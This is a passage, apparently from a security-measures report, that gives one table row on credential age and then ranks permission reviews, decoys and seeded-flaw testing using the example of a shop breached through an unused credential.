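| 8 | Age of credentials | Unknown | Very low | No demonstrated link |

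Decoys are better supported by evidence than permission reviews, but they rank second because they work only after an attack has begun. At the shop, a quarterly review of unused permissions could have found the credential around day 90, well before the attack on day 200. An organisation that mainly fears espionage might reasonably put decoys first.

A forecaster would rank seeded-flaw testing much higher because it is the only measure in the table that estimates how many weaknesses remain, even though it finds few weaknesses sooner.
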